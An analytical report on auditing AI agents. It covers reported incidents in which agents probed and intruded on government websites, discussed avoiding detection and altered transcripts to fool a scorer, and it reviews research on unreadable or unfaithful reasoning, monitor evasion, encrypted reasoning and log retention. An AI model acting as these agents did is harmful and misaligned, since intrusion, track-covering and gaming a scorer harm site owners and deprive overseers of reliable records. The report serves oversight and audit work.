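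The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) reports that the firm counted 55 further websites that agents had probed. They include those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic. Some news reports make the stronger claim that agents extracted data from all 55. The Securities and Exchange Commission said no private information had been accessed.

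The total also makes attribution look more certain than it is. In late September Transluce had found suspicious activity on CDC websites but could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. Transluce was similarly cautious about attributing 899 requests to Canada's national archives, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The tactics and dates resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but other companies' agents may behave similarly.

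### Missing records and the question of intent

The firm lacked several kinds of record. From 14 June, agents created accounts on the scanning service, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that scans made through an account can be private. Agents also sent data through a notification service that deletes messages after 12 hours by default. In those cases the firm could tell that data had probably moved, but not what the data was. It had neither the agents' transcripts nor the internal logs of the websites they visited, so it could not rule out access to sensitive data.

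Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of the firm, said it was "possible that the agents were deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks". Alternatively, the test set-up may have limited what the agents could do directly, so they used any outside service that could fetch a page or return a result, and some of those services happened to keep no lasting public record. Both explanations predict the same accounts and expired messages, so the firm could not choose between them. The headline of Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* presents the first explanation as fact.

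Some evidence supports the deliberate explanation. Agents on DseWiki discussed how to avoid detection, and Transluce links part of the scanning activity to the same group of agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) bases this link on shared targets, tactics and timing, including a collapse in scanning on the day the wiki edits stopped. But a message from one agent does not reveal why another opened an account elsewhere. An auditor would need the second agent's reasoning from just before it opened the account, and would want to know whether it had a public option that worked equally well. The Hugging Face investigators had this kind of reasoning when they concluded that agents altered transcripts to fool a scorer, but only OpenAI has it for the scanning activity.

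### The Medicare portal and the cost of waiting for notice

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had read both public and non-public files and had written files to an internal server, according to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI en la mira tras brecha en Gobierno de Australia*. Officials did not believe it had reached personal information but were still investigating.

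Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. By my calculation, that was 84 days after the access. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public address. It took another five days to reach the government's cyber security staff, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which draws on the Financial Times. Albanese made the incident public about a week later.

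Delays like this can destroy evidence. A website that keeps its logs for only 90 days, the period in Lowenstein Sandler's reconstruction test, would have had one day of relevant records left when this email reached the right people. Services Australia's log retention period is not public. The portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, so its logs may have contained signs of trouble in June, but the government appears to have learned of the access from OpenAI.

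It is unclear how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the problem and how much came between noticing and disclosing it. The first visits from its offices to DseWiki came three days after the Medicare access, so some staff probably knew that week that agents were misusing websites during research tasks, though they may not have known about the portal. By late September the company was reviewing past agent activity month by month and had notified dozens of organisations, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s risky AI agents crossed another line*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

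Outside researchers could not make up for the delay. In the scanning and archive records, Transluce found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. Its Australian case concerned a different site, the Institute of Health and Welfare, where agents retrieved a public file on 20 and 21 June. The public traces therefore seem not to include the more serious intrusion, which became known because OpenAI reported it.

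### An alarm from the operator's own network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was itself operating the agents in its incident, and it noticed the problem much sooner. Its technical paper dates the agents' unsanctioned activity to 25–28 July (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to AISI, the staff running the test began reviewing the agent's actions within minutes of the Tor alert on the morning of the 28th. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that they stopped the test and contained the incident in about an hour. AISI notified the affected users and businesses and had published its account by 5 August.

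AISI had an easier job than OpenAI. It was reviewing 122 runs, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym alone. Tor traffic also stands out, whereas an agent that reads and edits ordinary websites during a web research task produces traffic much more like what the task would normally produce. The same alarm might therefore not have caught the agents on DseWiki. Even at AISI, the activity had gone on for three days before the alert.

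The usefulness of a network alert also depends on what staff do next. After its alert on 27 June, OpenAI let the ExploitGym run continue, whereas AISI's staff opened the agent's records straight away. AISI's alert pointed them to one testing system, and the wider review found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, across 10 of the 122 runs, according to Scientific American. AISI has since said it will monitor agents' activity continuously and tighten its network controls, and Information Security Buzz reports that it has also committed to an independent review with METR.

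## Reasoning text that people cannot follow

The agents that attacked Hugging Face described their false tool calls in their chains of thought, which made those calls much easier for METR's investigators to identify. People can use a chain of thought as a log only while they can read it. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which does not necessarily keep the reasoning readable.

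### From mixed languages to meaningless sentences

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes an early case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. It placed no other constraint on the reasoning because the company suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response.

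For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and later added a reward for keeping to one language:

*language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought*

If the target language is English and 80 of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.8. DeepSeek reports that training with this reward slightly reduced the model's performance but made its reasoning more readable. The reward measures only the share of words in the target language, so a chain of thought written entirely in English can earn the full reward even if nobody can understand it.

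A reader who knows both languages can usually follow mixed text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a much stranger piece of reasoning that METR found while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. Its lines include "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and it ends with an announcement of the final code steps. Investigators could understand the shorthand on the Hugging Face message board once they knew an agent's name and task, but it is hard to see what context would explain these lines.

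In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose used an AI judge to look for meaningless passages in models' reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, leading reasoning models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning, and they performed considerably worse when the unreadable parts were removed. This suggests that at least some of the text was useful to them.

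### Testing readability with weaker models

A strong AI judge may understand text that other readers cannot follow. This matters because a small, cheap model may have to monitor a much more capable one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut off each chain of thought at many points, gave the text before each cut to a small model and recorded whether it reached the correct answer. The main score is the small model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points. For example, if it answered correctly 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the time at four evenly spaced points, the score would be 55%.

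GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models at 81%, came 11th on this score. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both 70% accurate, came first and third. More accurate models tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), so the results do not show that capable models are always harder to follow. The comparison also used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it provides little evidence about the hardest problems, where reasoning may be least readable.

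The score measures whether a model shows enough of its work, not only whether its words make sense. Reasoning in perfect English can score badly if it skips steps that a weaker model cannot fill in. Longer reasoning may contain more of these steps, but the ranking stayed broadly similar when the researchers adjusted for length. They also found some evidence that the score predicts how well weak models can check reasoning in mathematics and logic, and weaker evidence for reasoning that depends on facts.

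### Why the text becomes unreadable

**Rewarding only the answer** leaves a model's wording free to change. Sullivan and Koller turn this idea into a mathematical argument. They define language drift as the average, over prompts, of

*KL( human text given the prompt ‖ model text given the prompt )*

where "text" means the reasoning and the answer together. KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it becomes large when the model gives very low probability to text that people might well write.

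The researchers prove that drift has a finite limit if a model learns by imitating worked examples, because the examples are a fixed distance from human language. They find no such limit for reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer. Two models can earn the same reward for answering "16" even if one reasons in clear arithmetic and the other in gibberish. The proof shows only that drift is possible.

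A further theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can achieve. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. That conclusion goes further than the proof, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and people sometimes answer wrongly. A model that almost never gives a wrong answer therefore counts as far from human language, even if it reasons in perfect English.

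Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in this theorem can come from the answers. They reply that human-like reasoning usually leads to wrong answers on problems people struggle to solve, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then answered correctly would be using the words in a new sense. But a model could also write correct reasoning in ordinary words, as mathematicians do when they publish a new proof.

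Their experiments test the more modest claim that reinforcement learning produces more drift than imitation. The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times with each method. They then gave other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the trained model's answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For the Qwen model, there was almost no difference.

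According to the researchers, drift occurs when a model has to learn something new. Qwen, the exception, could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama could solve about 8% and Gemma about 3%. The explanation fits all three models, but one exception among three on a single set of problems is not much evidence. The researchers have not yet tested the theorem about limits on drift and reward.

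Llama models that had gone through separate runs of reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than Llama models trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. The Hugging Face agents often understood one another's messages immediately, but many of them were copies of one trained model. If an auditor uses a similar model that was trained separately to read such messages, it may not understand as much.

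**Pressure for brevity** could also change how a model writes. Long reasoning takes time and costs money, and a developer that penalises length makes short forms more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) prints reasoning from GPT-5.5 Thinking that begins "We need answer multiple choice." The small words are missing, but the meaning is clear. Brevity seems a good explanation for text like this but a poor one for "Ear illusions". Sullivan and Koller capped responses at 256 tokens during reinforcement learning, so their experiment cannot rule out pressure for brevity as a contributing cause.

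**Leftover text** may have no function. Training that rewards the final answer reinforces the whole response, so it can make useless words more likely if they happened to appear in successful attempts. These words could remain for a long time because they do little harm.

**Information that people cannot see** is the most worrying possibility for an auditor. Jose's results give it some support. Sullivan and Koller also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that models could still read but people could not. This shows that models can use text that is meaningless to people, but it does not show that the strange passages in ordinary reasoning work the same way.

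Deleting a passage does not settle the question, because deletion removes more than information. Each token a model writes also gives it another round of computation before it answers, so a model might benefit from extra words whatever they say. A better experiment would stop the model just after an unreadable passage, change the passage in several ways and let the model finish many times from each version. The explanations predict different effects on accuracy:

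| Change to the passage | Text has no function | Text only provides computing time | Text carries information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | No change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | No change | No change | Accuracy falls |
| Replace it with a plain translation of equal length | No change | No change | No change if the translation is right |

The experimenter would also need to make the same changes to readable passages, because an abrupt gap or a block of filler might itself confuse a model. Jose's deletions correspond to the first row, which cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect of losing computing time.

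Finding the cause in training requires a different experiment, in which a developer could train copies of one model on the same problems, with and without a length penalty and with and without a reward for readable reasoning. If only the copies with a length penalty became unreadable, the penalty would be the likely cause. If all the copies without a readability reward became unreadable, the better explanation would be that rewarding only the answer leaves the model free to reason in ways people can't follow.

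### Clear reasoning can still mislead

The agent's reasoning in the joinery firm's invented payment log was easy to read, but an auditor would still need to know whether the supplier's email really led the agent to change the account number. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer or action. Reasoning that is easy to read may be unfaithful, and a model may also write faithful reasoning that nobody can read.

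A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers.

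Du and colleagues studied the problem without changing the question. They took a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem, stopped it after each step and let the model finish 50 times from that point. The share of attempts that reached the original answer showed how likely that answer had become. If the share rose from 50% to 90% after a step, the step had mattered a great deal. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

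In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks, one suggesting that there might be an error in the problem set-up and the other that there might be an error in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the probability of the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign. Both remarks are in clear English, but a reader could not easily tell from the words alone which one mattered.

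Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty. Larger judges did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result possible given the measurement noise. Training a judge for the task helped considerably with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. The experiments used small Qwen models, mostly on mathematics, so the exact results may not apply to large agents that use tools.

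Some written reasoning may come after the model's answer is effectively fixed. When Du and colleagues turned on the smallest model's "thinking" mode, which makes it reason at greater length, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They left out the longest thinking responses, about 19% of the total, to save computing time. If those came from problems that were hard for the model, the 61% is too high.

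From a chain of thought, an auditor can therefore learn what the model wrote about, but often not which part determined its action. To test the payment agent's explanation, the auditor could rerun the agent many times with and without the supplier's email and compare how often it paid the new account. The auditor would need a reconstruction of the agent's input and access to the same model, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked for most of the agents.

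### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A monitor may only need to find out whether an agent took a hint, followed a certain method or tried to cheat, rather than fully explain its decision. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor can infer such facts from a chain of thought. Guan and colleagues published a set of tests for this in December 2025, and OpenAI describes them in the Astra system card. In these tests, one model performs a task, a second model reads some or all of the record and answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader provides the correct answer.

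In **intervention** tests, experimenters change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the question is whether the change influenced the answer. **Process** tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of several theorems, and the question is which steps the model took. In **outcome-property** tests, the question is about something experimenters can measure independently, such as whether a coding agent tried to cheat its scorer.

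The score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. In its basic form, it multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI found that monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was also generally easier to monitor. This makes models hard to compare, because a low monitorability score may mean that the reasoning is misleading or that there isn't much of it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore compares the language models Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths. Shorter reasoning does not always lower the score, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a version of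 Google's Gemma that refines many words at once instead of writing them one by one. This version reasoned more briefly than the ordinary Gemma but was about as easy to monitor.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the difference to shorter reasoning. Astra more often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and sometimes it wrote little or nothing before acting. The gap mostly narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Unlike an unreadable chain of thought, an empty one contains nothing for a translator or a more patient reader to recover.

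In one set of health questions and in a test of destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length. The experimenters' change affected its answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared unrelated to the change. In coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as a normal way of organising code, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording necessarily indicates deliberate concealment.

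The scores also depend on the monitor. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor for both models, and a model may be better at reading its own reasoning than another's, which could have made Astra look worse. OpenAI's staff checked one of the tests by hand and found that most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only each model's actions and final answers, in some tests because Astra's answers referred more openly to the information that had influenced them. But Astra generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything.

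OpenAI also tested whether the models could avoid detection when told to do so. Astra could control how its reasoning looked much better than earlier models could, and it sometimes avoided detection. Monitors with access to its actions detected sabotage much more reliably than those with access only to its chain of thought. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

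These results make records of actions more important to an auditor. If an agent can do more without writing out its reasoning, the absence of something from its written reasoning is weaker evidence that the agent did not consider it. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave as intended in new situations.

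### Models that compute more between words

The decline may be partly because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing. Another proposed explanation is Astra's internal design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, but *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) treats this as speculation.

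Even when it reasons in text, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a series of layers that change the numbers. An ordinary model goes through the layers once before producing the next token, while a looped model sends the hidden state through some or all of the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, has 48 layers and normally uses them four times, so each token goes through 192 rounds of processing. The extra processing produces no text, and it may reduce the model's need to write down its intermediate steps.

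To test this, the researchers ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. They included hints in the questions, such as a user's correct guess at the answer, and checked whether the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence on the result. When the models were asked to conceal this influence, extra loops made it harder to detect on three of the eight tasks. On the logic task, for example, the smaller model's score fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. Scores on the other five tasks did not decline comparably.

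Wang and colleagues report that shorter answers and harder problems do not fully explain the falls. But the Ouro models are small and normally use four loops, so the runs with eight may not show how a model designed for eight would behave. The researchers also found no consistent difference in monitorability between looped models and ordinary ones of similar size or depth. On this evidence, looping can reduce monitorability in some conditions, but it is far from certain that looping caused the decline in Astra.

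Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking looping further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

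### What a log of hidden states would contain

A log of internal reasoning would consist of arrays of numbers, each labeled with its token, layer and loop. Suppose a model has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state and writes 1,000 tokens. Saving the state once for each of four loops would produce about 8.2 million numbers, or 16 megabytes at two bytes each (own arithmetic). Saving it after all 192 rounds of processing would take about 790 megabytes. The 1,000 tokens would take only a few kilobytes as text.

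An operator might not need to store all the hidden states of a model that still writes text between its internal steps. The model and the tokens it has processed determine those states, so anyone who kept the exact model and all the tokens could rerun the calculation and recover nearly the same numbers. The transcript would remain the main record, but it would be of little use for recovering the hidden states if the provider had deleted or changed the model.

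Auditing is harder when two models exchange hidden states directly, because these are arrays of numbers and there is no message in words to store. The log would need to contain the numbers themselves, or everything required to recalculate them, along with the sender, the receiver, the time and the exact version of each model. The versions matter because the same array could represent one thing in the model that produced it and something else in a model with different training.

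Researchers have several ways to relate hidden states to words. The simplest, called the logit lens, applies the model's final step early to show which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped at that point. In a looped model, this could show that "Paris" was the leading candidate after the second loop and "Lyon" after the fourth. The method can miss information that the model has stored for later use.

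A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in a model's hidden states. A researcher could train one on cases where the model was or was not given a hint, then use it to check new cases for signs of a hint. The probe can only test for hints, and it may instead detect something that merely accompanied them in the training examples, such as longer prompts.

Other tools use a language model to describe hidden states in sentences. These descriptions are the easiest to read, but they can be fluent and wrong, and the reader has no original text to compare them with. An auditor can check a description by altering the hidden state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the description is correct. For example, if a description of the payment agent's state includes "the supplier has changed banks", removing that information should make the agent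 more likely to pay the old account. This check requires access to the model's internal workings, which an operator that rents a model through an interface usually does not have.

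## Reasoning that providers encrypt or summarise

An operator that rents a commercial model usually can't read its full chain of thought. Suppose the joinery firm's payment agent ran on a current Claude model with default settings. Line 3 of the log, where the model mentioned the supplier's new bank details, would contain an empty text field and a long string of letters and digits, which is a copy of the model's reasoning encrypted with a key that Anthropic holds.

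The firm receives the string because its software has to send it back. An agent pauses whenever it calls a tool, and the software makes a new request containing the conversation so far and the tool's result. If the software also returns the encrypted reasoning, the model can continue from its earlier thoughts without the firm reading them. OpenAI and Google use similar systems.

### What the customer's log contains

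According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, as of November 2026, customers can request a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a different model, but no setting returns the original text. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as returning its full reasoning and the later Claude 4 models as returning summaries. Some users have learned of the change from their own files. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening session logs saved by Anthropic's coding agent and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text.

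OpenAI provides summaries only to customers who ask for them, and some must first verify their organisation. By default, it stores each response, and the customer continues the conversation by citing the response's ID. If the customer turns storage off, OpenAI sends the encrypted reasoning for the customer to keep. In a forum post from July 2025, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a user reports that OpenAI's interface rejected a request for the encrypted reasoning of a stored response. If that restriction still applies, customers on default settings don't get even an encrypted copy of the reasoning.

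Google also makes summaries optional and calls its encrypted reasoning a "thought signature". Some blocks of Gemini's reasoning have a signature but no summary, according to *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of Google's guide.

An auditor can often tell whether a model reasoned even when the reasoning text is missing. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic returns no reasoning block if Claude skips reasoning on a simple request, so a block with an empty field usually means that Anthropic withheld the text. This matters because a provider can decrypt reasoning later only if the model produced some.

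Some recent Claude models also write short progress notes for the user, which arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning. When a customer turns summaries on, Anthropic does not mark which blocks summarise reasoning and which summarise notes. An auditor could therefore mistake a progress note for a summary of the model's private reasoning.

### What the encrypted reasoning can verify

Providers check the encrypted reasoning when a customer sends it back. An auditor can use these checks to look for changes in a saved conversation, but the checks have large gaps.

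| Provider | What the provider checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude produced the block and, on the newest models, the instructions, tools and messages before it are the same | Text that someone adds to an empty reasoning field |
| OpenAI | From GPT-6.2 onwards, the content before the reasoning contains no insertions or edits | Deletion of whole items |
| Google | With Gemini 3 models, the first tool call in each step of the current turn has its signature | Changes to signatures in earlier turns, and tool calls with a dummy signature |

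Suppose an employee at the joinery firm edits the invoice in line 2 to list the account ending 7741, which makes the payment look correct. If the agent used GPT-6.2 and the firm sent the edited conversation back, OpenAI would discard the reasoning in line 3 and report a "prefix mismatch". But deleting the tool call and its result together would not by itself trigger that warning. The check on the reasoning in line 3 would also miss a change to the payment in line 5, because it covers only what came before that reasoning.

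Google lets developers bypass its signature check when they need to add a tool call that Gemini did not make, for example when they move a conversation from another company's model. Google's *Thought Signatures* lists two dummy signatures for doing this, one of which is `skip_thought_signature_validator`, but discourages their use. An auditor should search the log for both strings before concluding that Gemini made every call in it.

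A failed check is also weak evidence of tampering. OpenAI discards reasoning when a customer switches to a different family of models or moves the conversation to another organisation. Anthropic restricts blocks from several recent models to the account that produced them or a linked one, so an outside auditor may have to work through the customer's account. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read the blocks that either produces, so a customer who switches to any other model loses the earlier reasoning without an error message.

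An auditor might try to get around the encryption by continuing the conversation and asking the model why it paid the new account. Anthropic may refuse the request if it looks like an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. If the model does answer, its answer is new text that the auditor cannot compare with the encrypted reasoning.

### How long providers keep their own copies

The provider may have a readable copy, but usually not for long. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, and may keep them longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. OpenAI says these logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. It does not mention raw reasoning there, so a customer would need to ask whether the logs include it. OpenAI separately stores responses made through its main interface for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage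 off.

In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic similarly commits to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services whose storage the customer controls. Google kept prompts, context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days as of February 2026. Google Cloud had different terms. As of September 2025, it stored flagged prompts for up to 30 days, and customers could ask to opt out.

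The Medicare incident shows how short these periods are. OpenAI notified the Australian agency 84 days after its agent gained access. OpenAI was running the agent itself, so its customer terms did not apply. If a customer had been running it, a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted the records of that access 54 days before the notice, and one with a 55-day limit would have deleted them 29 days before (own arithmetic).

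Some customers agree terms under which the provider keeps even less. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as not storing customer data after returning the response, except where needed to comply with the law or prevent misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which might show an investigator that a request looked dangerous, but not the agent's reasoning when it made the request.

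Under OpenAI's zero-retention terms, the customer receives the encrypted reasoning with each response, and this may be the only lasting copy. Investigators could then read the reasoning months later only if the customer had saved it and the provider was able and willing to decrypt it. The providers describe decryption only as a way to continue a conversation. A customer that suspects an incident should therefore immediately save every encrypted block and ask the provider to preserve its own records.

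Providers have begun to limit zero retention for their most capable models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced new terms for customers with zero-retention agreements. These customers must turn on retention in any workspace where they use the models Anthropic designates, but they can leave their other workspaces unchanged. On Google Cloud, the rule covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers must share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

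OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models after giving a customer written notice. In one version, it keeps encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires them to. In another, which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that a classifier has flagged. Both versions make some evidence more likely to survive, but OpenAI designed them for its own monitoring, and they don't give the customer a right to see the reasoning.

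### Why providers withhold the text

Providers encrypt or summarise reasoning partly because a rival could collect it and train its own model to imitate the original, a process called distillation. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing encrypted reasoning as safeguards against this. Anthropic says more broadly that summaries prevent misuse.

Raw reasoning may also contain things that users should not see. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that it can include harmful content or reveal a developer's private instructions. Developers can run OpenAI's open gpt-oss models themselves and read their reasoning, but OpenAI advises them not to show the raw text to end users. This is a good reason to keep the text off a public website, but in the same guide OpenAI treats access for analysis and safety research as legitimate.

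There is also a safety argument for keeping raw reasoning secret. If every customer could read it, a provider would have a strong incentive to train its models to reason politely. The text might then become a less accurate record of what the model was doing, which would make auditors' work harder too.

None of these reasons rules out access for a vetted third party under a confidentiality agreement. Distillation needs a large amount of text, while an investigation of one payment may need only a few pages. Giving access to a small group of auditors would also create little pressure to make the reasoning presentable. OpenAI let METR's investigators read the raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs, which shows that such access is possible, but those runs were OpenAI's own. For a customer's agent, the agreement would also have to cover the customer's data and that of anyone else whose information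 the agent had handled.

The harder problem is that the provider can decide who sees the full reasoning. McCanna reports that customers need an enterprise agreement to obtain Claude's. An investigation may concern whether the provider's model was at fault, which gives the provider a reason to refuse. An agreement made before an incident, with a named auditor and a deadline for handing over the text, would be much more useful than a request made afterwards.

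### Checking hidden reasoning without reading it

Researchers have proposed ways to check some facts about hidden reasoning while keeping the text secret. In *CoIn* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues address the number of reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but cannot count. A dishonest provider could overstate the number or pad the reasoning with cheap filler. The proposed check works in four steps:

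1. The provider converts each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and makes a short fingerprint of each embedding.
2. It combines the fingerprints in a tree with one final fingerprint at the top. Changing any token would change the final fingerprint, so the provider can't quietly alter the set later.
3. An auditor selects some of the tokens. The provider supplies their embeddings and enough of the tree to show that they belong to it.
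4. Trained models compare the embeddings with the surrounding reasoning and the final answer to see whether the tokens look relevant or like filler.

The researchers report that the method detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. This is the best result, so a customer should not expect it in every case.

If 20% of the tokens are filler and the auditor selects ten at random, the chance of selecting at least one filler token is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the relevance check recognises only half of the filler, the chance of catching any falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% (own arithmetic). Selecting more tokens would raise these chances, but each embedding may reveal something about the text that the provider wants to keep secret.

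The method assumes that the provider will cooperate and that both sides trust the auditor. The provider also builds the tree, which proves that the tokens in it have not changed but not that the model produced them. A provider could therefore add plausible, relevant reasoning that the model never used. A relevance check might also mistake strange but useful passages for padding.

A successful check would show that the joinery firm had paid for a reasonable number of tokens, but not whether the model had identified the bank details as suspicious. The provider could answer that question without releasing the text by running an auditor's questions over the raw reasoning and returning only the answers. The auditor would still need some assurance that the provider had used the right text and had not changed the answers.

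### How closely summaries match the reasoning

Customers can often read only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but gives no measurement to support this. AISI, which had only summaries of the reasoning in its own incident, was more cautious. There is little published evidence on how much of the reasoning summaries fail to preserve.

A summary can be accurate and still omit the detail an auditor needs. The raw reasoning in line 3 was "Supplier's email gives new bank details. Invoice is due. Pay it." A summariser might write, "The invoice is due, so I will pay it." This is true, but it leaves out the only mention of the email. A summariser designed to keep the main idea may drop the bank details because nothing shows at the time that they will matter three months later.

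Summaries of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are also more detailed in the first few lines than in the rest. If a concern appears early in a summary and then disappears, the summariser may have dropped it even though the model's reasoning still included it.

A summary can leave out details that the reasoning included, and the reasoning may already have left out things that influenced the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model mentions a hint in 60% of the cases where the hint influenced it, and the summariser keeps 90% of those mentions. The hint would then appear in only 54% of the summaries. Even a good summariser therefore makes a missing detail harder to interpret, because either the model or the summariser may have left it out.

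Researchers could use the monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues developed to measure how much useful evidence a summary loses. They would run each test once with the raw reasoning and once with a summary, then compare the scores. The gpt-oss models are suitable for this because their raw reasoning is available. But the result would apply only to the summariser in the experiment, and a commercial provider may use a different one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have both the raw reasoning and their own summaries, so they could run the test on the products customers use and publish the error rates.

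## Following one request through many model and tool calls

An operator that cannot read a model's reasoning can still record which agents, models and tools handled a request, and in what order. This becomes difficult when several agents on different servers share the work, because each server keeps its own log and handles many requests at once. Software engineers had the same problem before AI agents existed, because one click in an online shop may run dozens of programs. They solved it with tracing, and OpenTelemetry is an open standard for it.

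### How a trace works

The first program to receive a request gives it a random trace ID. Every program that works on the request then records each of its operations as a span, which contains the trace ID, the span's own ID, a start and end time, and fields that describe the operation. The span also contains the ID of its parent, which is the span for the operation that started it. An auditor can gather all the spans with one trace ID and use the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree.

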